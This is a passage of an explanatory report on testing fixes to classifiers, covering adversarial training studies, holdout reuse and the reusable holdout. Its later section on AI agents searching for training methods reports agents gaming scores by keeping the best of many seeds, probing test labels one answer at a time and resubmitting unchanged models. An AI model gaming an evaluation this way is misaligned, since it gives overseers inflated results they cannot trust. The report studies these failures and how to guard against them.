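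A sample six times as large would contain about 12 injuries that the first classifier missed. If adversarial training had halved the misses without causing new ones, the retrained classifier would catch about six of these, just enough for a statistically significant result. People would have had to label about 600,000 snippets, and even then the result could easily have fallen short of significance by chance.

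The researchers also estimated how often an injury would get through if the classifier kept rejecting continuations until one passed. The estimates were 3.0 per 100,000 accepted continuations for the first classifier and 2.2 for the last. But the 95% intervals were 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6, and the researchers thought the true uncertainty was probably larger.

The researchers' comparison of the classifiers at 20 thresholds between 0.01% and 10% is better evidence against a large benefit. Classifiers miss more injuries at the higher thresholds, which makes differences easier to see, but the researchers saw no meaningful difference between the curves. A paired test at one of these thresholds would have been more informative than inspecting a graph.

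The last classifier's false-alarm rate was one percentage point lower than the first's, or almost 1,000 fewer false alarms on this sample. The difference is too large to come from the choice of snippets, but the attacks may not have caused it either. Each classifier was the best of 25 training runs with different settings and seeds, and the false-alarm rate had risen after the first two kinds of attack.

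The doubled search time is also hard to interpret because the failures changed. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that contractors tended to write borderline or ambiguous passages, especially against the more robust classifiers. One researcher rated ten passages per classifier for severity, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. In the most severe passage that fooled the first classifier, a character has lost a hand. In the most severe one that fooled the last, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died.

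If contractors turned to milder injuries because obvious ones no longer worked, the doubling in search time understates how much harder blatant failures were to find. But the researchers could still produce more blatant failures with the same tool by using different tactics, so the time needed to find a failure depends on who is searching as well as on the classifier. Training on borderline passages may also do little to improve results on natural data if ordinary stories mostly describe injuries plainly.

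### Training on inputs written to fool a model

The injury classifiers made so few mistakes on ordinary stories that there was little to gain or lose. When a model makes many mistakes on ordinary inputs, training it on adversarial examples can make it worse.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to read the opening of a Wikipedia article and write five questions whose answers were in the text. They randomly assigned some workers to receive a bonus for each question that a language model got wrong, and others to write without a model. They then trained models on equal numbers of questions about the same passages, so neither the passages nor the amount of data could explain any difference between the models. The models had to pick out an answer from a passage, which is harder than choosing between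 two labels.

The table shows how often RoBERTa, an older language model, gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind. Workers had tried to fool a different model, BERT.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample of attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 48.0% | 42.9% |
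| Adversarial questions from an earlier study | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| New ordinary questions | 67.9% | 72.5% | 74.4% |
| Questions about news articles | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| Trivia questions | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on questions that had fooled a model improved results on other adversarial questions but worsened them on most of the ordinary ones. When the researchers trained BERT instead, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets. DROP was an exception in many of the comparisons. It requires arithmetic, and its creators had also built it by trying to fool a model.

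Keeping only the successful attempts made the damage worse. Workers who wanted the bonus seem to have noticed which kinds of questions the model answered well and avoided them. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when". The same number of attempts to fool BERT included 103 such questions, and the successful attempts included 50. Training on the successful attempts therefore gives a model few examples of questions about dates.

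Developers usually add failure cases to their existing training data instead of replacing it. Kaushik and colleagues also tested this approach, adding the questions that had fooled BERT to 23,100 original training questions. RoBERTa's accuracy on held-out questions from the original source fell only slightly, from 73.5% to 72.6%. But its accuracy on questions about news articles fell from 38.6% to 33.9%, whereas adding the same number of ordinary questions raised it to 44.2%. Testing only on the original source would have missed most of the harm. Developers of a message filter could make the same mistake if they tested a fix only on messages from one country or age group.

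In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round of attacks was not enough. They ran 20 rounds of a task in which workers wrote sentences that did or did not follow from one of ten paragraphs. One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Another group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 remained after other workers checked the labels.

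Researchers wrote a separate test of 1,000 sentences about the same paragraphs, without trying to fool a model, and later removed 21 with doubtful labels. After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences did best on this test. By round 20, the model trained on attacks against the regularly updated model was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, a significant difference in a McNemar test.

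Several differences between the studies could explain the opposite results. Workers attacking a model that never changes can keep exploiting the same weakness, but they must look for new ones when the model learns from their attacks. The sentences written against the updated model were more varied and complex than the ordinary ones. This can't be the whole explanation, since attacks on the unchanging model also gave better results than ordinary data after 20 rounds. Wallace and colleagues suggest that varied, difficult examples are hard for a model to learn from in small numbers and help only when there are enough of them. They also trained on all the sentences with verified labels, including those that had failed to fool the model. In the question-answering study, a random sample of attempts likewise gave better results than successful attempts alone.

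The tests were also very different. The models in the 20-round study had seen about 700 training sentences for each of the ten paragraphs in the test. On two outside datasets, the models from all three groups did about as well as one another and the starting model. The repeated rounds of attacks therefore produced a better model for these ten paragraphs but made little difference on the outside datasets. This result would be encouraging for a messaging service whose suite covers most of the veiled threats it receives, but less so for one whose users keep inventing new kinds. Each adversarial sentence also cost about twice as much to collect.

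### Repairs aimed at particular weaknesses

Later researchers generated training data to fix specific weaknesses and checked the results on ordinary data. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repaired image classifiers, including one that decides whether a person in a photograph is wearing lipstick. They looked for attributes, such as red hair, that were rare in the data and on which the classifier did worse than average. They then used an image generator to give people in training photographs red hair, checked the edits with a vision-language model, and retrained the classifier on both the original and edited images.

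The classifier was right on 559 of 621 real photographs of people with red hair before the repair and on 567 or 568 afterwards (the paper's count and percentage differ by one photograph), a gain of about 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy on all 20,000 validation photographs also rose by about one point, from 90.68%, so people with red hair benefited only slightly more than everyone else.

Totals like these are not enough for a paired test. If the repair corrected the answers for eight photographs of people with red hair and broke none, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. If it corrected 20 and broke 12, the net gain is the same, but the McNemar statistic is only 2.0, which chance could easily produce. Reporting how many answers the repair corrected and how many it broke would let readers tell these cases apart.

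In a second experiment, the researchers classified ten kinds of household object and added 100 edited images to the training data. Accuracy rose from 69.90% to 74.76% on pink objects and from 65.85% to 75.61% on fabric ones. It did not change on objects with rocks in the background, which the fix had not targeted. The percentages for pink objects match 72 and 77 correct answers out of 103, so the gain of almost five points probably means that five more pictures were classified correctly.

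For a different lipstick classifier, built on CLIP, adding images of people with yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points. Adding images of people with red hair, on whom the classifier had not been doing badly, lowered accuracy on that group by 0.81 points. Xu and colleagues take this as a reason to diagnose a weakness before adding data. But the loss amounts to only about five more misclassified photographs, so a rerun with another seed might reverse it.

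Regression to the mean may have inflated all these gains, because the researchers measured each repair on the same validation images they had used to find the weaknesses. They could have avoided this by choosing the weaknesses on half of the images and measuring the repair on the other half.

Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots*, tried a similar repair on text classifiers. A program reworded inputs until the classifier confidently gave the wrong answer. Either people or GPT-3.5 then suggested what had gone wrong and wrote new training examples. After retraining, the number of confident errors on reworded inputs fell by an average of 19.5% with GPT-3.5's examples and 16.8% with people's examples. In one of the six tests of people's examples, the number of these errors rose by 5.5%.

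Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within one percentage point in every test, which Lippmann and colleagues describe as consistent. But a change this small can still matter. On one test of 1,725 sentence pairs, accuracy fell from 82.38% to 81.57% with the language model's examples, or about 14 more errors. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would make a fifth more errors if its accuracy fell by one point. The same fall would cause the message filter to make 10,000 more mistakes a day, compared with the 100 extra veiled threats it catches.

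## Repeated testing and new searches after a fix

Developers usually try several fixes, and each fix's score influences what they try next. A held-out test becomes less trustworthy each time they use it this way, even if nobody reads its cases or trains on them.

Suppose the developers of the message filter produce 20 new versions, each of which truly misses 35% of veiled threats. They test each version on 200 held-out threats, which gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true rate, so the best version will appear to miss about 29%. The developers will probably choose that version and expect it to miss 29% of veiled threats in use, but it will miss 35%.

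The table shows the best result to expect by chance when every version truly misses 35%.

| Versions tried | Best miss rate on 200 threats | Best miss rate on 1,000 threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 31% | 33% |
| 20 | 29% | 32% |
| 100 | 27% | 31% |

Versions of one filter tend to miss the same threats, which makes their scores more alike and reduces the bias. If the correlation between two versions' results on the same threat is 0.5, the best score among 20 versions will be about 30.5%.

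### When scores guide the next attempt

The table assumes the developers decided on all the versions in advance. The bias can be much larger if they use each score to design the next version. Suppose adding threats about pets to the training data lowers the miss rate from 35% to 33%, so the developers keep them. Adding threats about workplaces then raises it to 34%, so they take those out. Both changes could be due to chance, but each decision fits the filter a little more closely to these 200 threats.

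In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect on artificial data. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 numerical features each and assigned one of two labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half the cases for training and held out the other half. A simulated analyst picked the features that correlated best with the labels in the training half, then dropped any that did not correlate in the same direction in the held-out half. With 500 features selected, the resulting classifier was right on over 63% of the held-out cases. The best of a million random classifiers chosen in advance would be expected to score only about 52.4% on a test of that size.

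Hardt (2015) warns in *The reusable holdout* that the same thing can happen to a benchmark a company uses internally to test improvements before deploying them.

### Ways to protect a test

The simplest protection is a final test set that the developers use once, after choosing a version. In the example, the chosen version would score 29% on the first set but about 35% on the final one. This requires a second set of labelled cases, and to find 250 natural veiled threats, the developers would have to label about 3,900 more messages. If the version fails, they will need another set for the next one.

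Limiting the number of looks requires no extra labels, but it gives the developers less guidance. With five looks instead of 20, the best result in the example would be 31% instead of 29%.

The person who holds the test can also give shorter answers, which Dwork and colleagues point out reveal little about the held-out data. Ten answers of "pass" or "fail" have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, so the developers' choices can depend on the data in at most 1,024 ways. If the developers stop at the first pass, every earlier version must have failed, so only one history can precede each look at the data. The chance of a false pass is then at most the sum of the chances of a false pass at each look.

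Suppose a version passes if it misses at most 50 of 200 cases, or 25%. A version with a true miss rate of 35% has about a 0.2% chance of passing, so the chance that any of 20 such versions passes is at most about 4%. A version with a true miss rate of 20% would pass more than 95% of the time. But developers whose version fails will not know whether it missed 26% or 60% of the cases.

The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed, gives more detailed answers. A program controls access to the held-out data, and in the case of the message filter it would work like this:

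1. The developers submit a version of the filter. The program calculates its miss rate on a training set, which the developers can see, and on the holdout set, which they cannot.
2. The program checks whether the two rates differ by more than a tolerance, such as 4 points. It adds random noise to this comparison so that the answer depends very little on any single case.
3. If the difference is within the tolerance, the program returns only the training rate. The developers learn that the holdout roughly agrees and nothing else about it.
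4. If the difference is larger, the program returns the holdout rate with some noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

On the random labels, this method prevented the false gain, but its tolerance made the reported accuracy off by up to 4 points. The number of versions it can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them overfit. The number of overfitted versions it can handle grows only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes this limit and proposes an alternative.

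The message filter's developers would have two difficulties with this method. With 200 threats, the ordinary sampling error is 3.4 points before the program adds noise, whereas Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 held-out cases in their experiment. The filter would also do much better on the generated threats it trained on than on natural ones, so nearly every submission would exceed the tolerance and use up the budget. To avoid this, the developers would need a second set of natural threats to replace the training set.

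Developers can also collect fresh cases by following the same written procedure as before. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test. If reuse had caused these drops, later models' gains on the old tests should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, gains on the old tests came with even larger gains on the new ones, and the models ranked in nearly the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse had contributed little to the drops.

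These tests are large, which helps explain the result. ImageNet's public test set has 50,000 photographs, so the best of 20 equally good classifiers would gain only about 0.4 points by chance, compared with 6 points on the 200 threats. The drop in accuracy is another reason to run the old filter on fresh cases.

### AI agents that search for fixes

AI agents can now try far more fixes than people can, which makes repeated testing a more serious problem. Two studies from 2026 give examples, though both are about methods for training language models rather than repairing a classifier.

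In the August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 for the search for training methods described earlier. For most of the ten failures, the agents tried between 150 and 220 methods on small language models. They received scores on three to five public benchmarks but never saw the test questions. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

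share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half the gap to 1.00. The researchers combined the improvements across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any one benchmark does not improve.

On the benchmarks that guided the search, the share of the gap closed by the best method ranged from 26% for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), with a median of 59%. Chen and colleagues warn that these numbers are too high because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. Partly for this reason, they do not treat the agents' lead over 28 human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing scores, as a direct comparison. On deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap in the main run, and Anthropic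 reports an average of 85% over several runs. The result therefore does not depend on one lucky run, although each run's figure is still that of its best method.

The top-scoring method beat the original model on the withheld benchmark for all ten failures, but that benchmark was sometimes quite similar to those used in the search. For power seeking, for example, it consisted of different games from the same collection.

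By contrast, one team of agents tuned on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Three other teams each tuned on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods produced almost no average change on benchmarks the teams had not used for tuning.

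For each failure, the researchers then picked the leading method that did best on the withheld benchmark. This made the withheld benchmark part of the selection, so they needed another test. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested over several turns. A judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The chosen methods did better than the original models on almost every failure and conversation length.

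For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from other parts of the ranking. The table gives the average ratings, where lower means safer.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest-ranked | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

If a rating of 1 counts as perfect, the winning method for prompt injection closed 86% of the gap in the audit, similar to its 79% on the benchmarks. The winning method for deception closed only 28% in the audit, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The two scales measure different things, partly because the audit counts only the worst moment of a conversation, so the difference between audit and benchmark results does not precisely measure overfitting.

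On both failures, mid-ranked methods did about as well in the audit as the winners. The upper half of the ranking may mostly reflect luck and benchmark quirks, but four methods per failure are too few to tell. Chen and colleagues leave the question open.

The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked with. The check for side effects was weaker, because with 200 test prompts it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods still passed.

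In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The search used the Petri rating as its score, so the 65% is biased upward in the same way as the benchmark results in the main study.

An earlier study had much less success when it moved to a production model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 try to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days on a dataset of chat preferences.

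According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on coding worse. The researchers then tried just one of the leading methods, in a simple form, on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that a better implementation might have worked.

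Wen and colleagues also found agents gaming the score through unlimited submissions. Some trained many copies with different random seeds, kept the best-scoring one and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out the correct labels of test cases by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose. Anyone who gets exact scores on the filter's 200 held-out threats could do the same, because each miss changes the miss rate by half a percentage point.

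Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks. In the later study, 26 of the 39 cheating attempts were resubmissions of an unchanged model, and one of these reached the top three for its failure.

A withheld test does not always expose such tricks. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the model to choose it. Wen and colleagues report that methods exploiting patterns like this also did well on harder, separately collected test questions, because those questions contained the same patterns. They recommend testing on entirely new datasets. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues more generally that optimisation leaves the mistakes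 that reviewers are least likely to catch. Similarly, if developers keep improving a filter until it passes their tests, the remaining failures are likely to be of kinds the tests do not cover.

### Searching again

To find a fixed filter's failures, people have to run a new search on the fixed version. Rerunning the messages that fooled the old filter is not enough. Those messages were selected because the old filter failed on them, so any new version will look better on them, even if it is no better overall.

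The number of failures found in the fixed filter means little without a comparison, so testers should search the old filter with the same effort. Suppose ten people spend two hours on each version, trying to write veiled threats that get through. Half start with the old filter and half with the new one, because people get better with practice. Nobody tells them which version they are attacking, since someone who knows about the fix might try harder or avoid the kinds of threat it covers. Reviewers, who also don't know the version, then discard any message that is not a threat.

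| | Old filter | Fixed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of searching | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts | 300 | 280 |
| Threats that got through | 210 | 112 |
| Successes per hour | 10.5 | 5.6 |
| Successes per attempt | 70% | 40% |

The fix has roughly halved successes per hour. Hours are usually the better measure of an attacker's effort, but attempts matter more if the service suspends accounts after a few flagged messages. If people have to think longer about each message after the fix, successes per hour will fall more than successes per attempt.

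One person's attempts resemble each other, so we calculate uncertainty across the ten searchers, not across individual attempts. On average, each searcher had 4.9 fewer successes per hour against the fixed filter. If the ten differences have a standard deviation of 3, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is about 2.8 to 7.0. Even so, this does not establish that the filter misses fewer natural threats. Redwood Research found that search times doubled but the natural miss rate stayed the same.

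Next, the developers run the old filter on the 112 threats that got past the fixed one. Suppose the old filter also misses 84 of them. Those are old failures that the fix did not correct. The fix may have caused the other 28 failures, because the old filter catches those threats.

Some of the 28 may come from retraining itself. If a version retrained without the fix also misses 20 of them, the new training data is probably responsible for at most eight. All 112 threats are in the set because the fixed filter missed them, and searchers who discover a new weakness will keep exploiting it, so the share of new misses in the set, a quarter, may not be the share in natural data. In the earlier paired test on 300 natural veiled threats, only 10 of the fixed filter's 105 misses were new.

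The searchers should spend some of their time on threats of any kind, since a fix for veiled threats may have weakened the filter elsewhere. Once the developers train another version on the new failures, they can no longer use those failures to test it, so that version needs a new search.

### Checks after release

Before releasing the fixed filter, the developers should write down what they expect, just as they wrote down the pass rule before the held-out test. Based on the stored messages, they expect 14,825 flags a day, 5,445 false alarms and 140 missed veiled threats.

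The team can check the number of flags on the first day without labelling anything. If the filter flags 20,000 messages, someone may have installed it with the wrong threshold, or the messages may have changed. Running the old filter silently on the same traffic helps to show which happened. If its flags have risen from 14,230 to about 19,000, the traffic has changed. If they are still near 14,230, the new filter was probably installed incorrectly.

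Checking the miss rate requires labeled messages, and the developers should sample them the same way before and after release. Suppose that, before release, the new filter missed 30% of 250 veiled threats found with the simple detector. The true miss rate is 35%, but the detector tends to find more obvious threats. This bias should affect both measurements. In the first week after release, people use the same detector and label messages until they have another 250 veiled threats. If the miss rate has not changed, the new result should be between about 22% and 38%, allowing for chance in both samples.

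That range covers only sampling error. OpenAI's forecasts for its language models were typically off by a factor of 1.5, partly because users and their conversations changed. So if the forecast is 140 missed threats a day, the actual number could easily be 95 or 210. The developers should decide beforehand how large a difference would make them investigate or return to the old filter.

If the observed miss rate is 45%, the developers can run the old and fixed filters on threats from before and after release. If the fixed filter does much worse on the new threats than on the earlier ones, while the old filter's miss rate is unchanged, users may have found wordings that get past the fix, which the developers can identify from the new threats. If both filters do worse on the new threats, veiled threats have probably become harder to detect in general. If the fixed filter does equally badly on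 the earlier threats, the forecast was probably too optimistic, perhaps because the developers had used those threats to choose among versions.

Repeated checks after release also produce false alarms. A team that compares the miss rate with a 95% range every week will see two or three results outside it in a year even if nothing changes. The team could respond to one such result by labelling another sample, and withdraw the fix only if the second sample gives a similar result.
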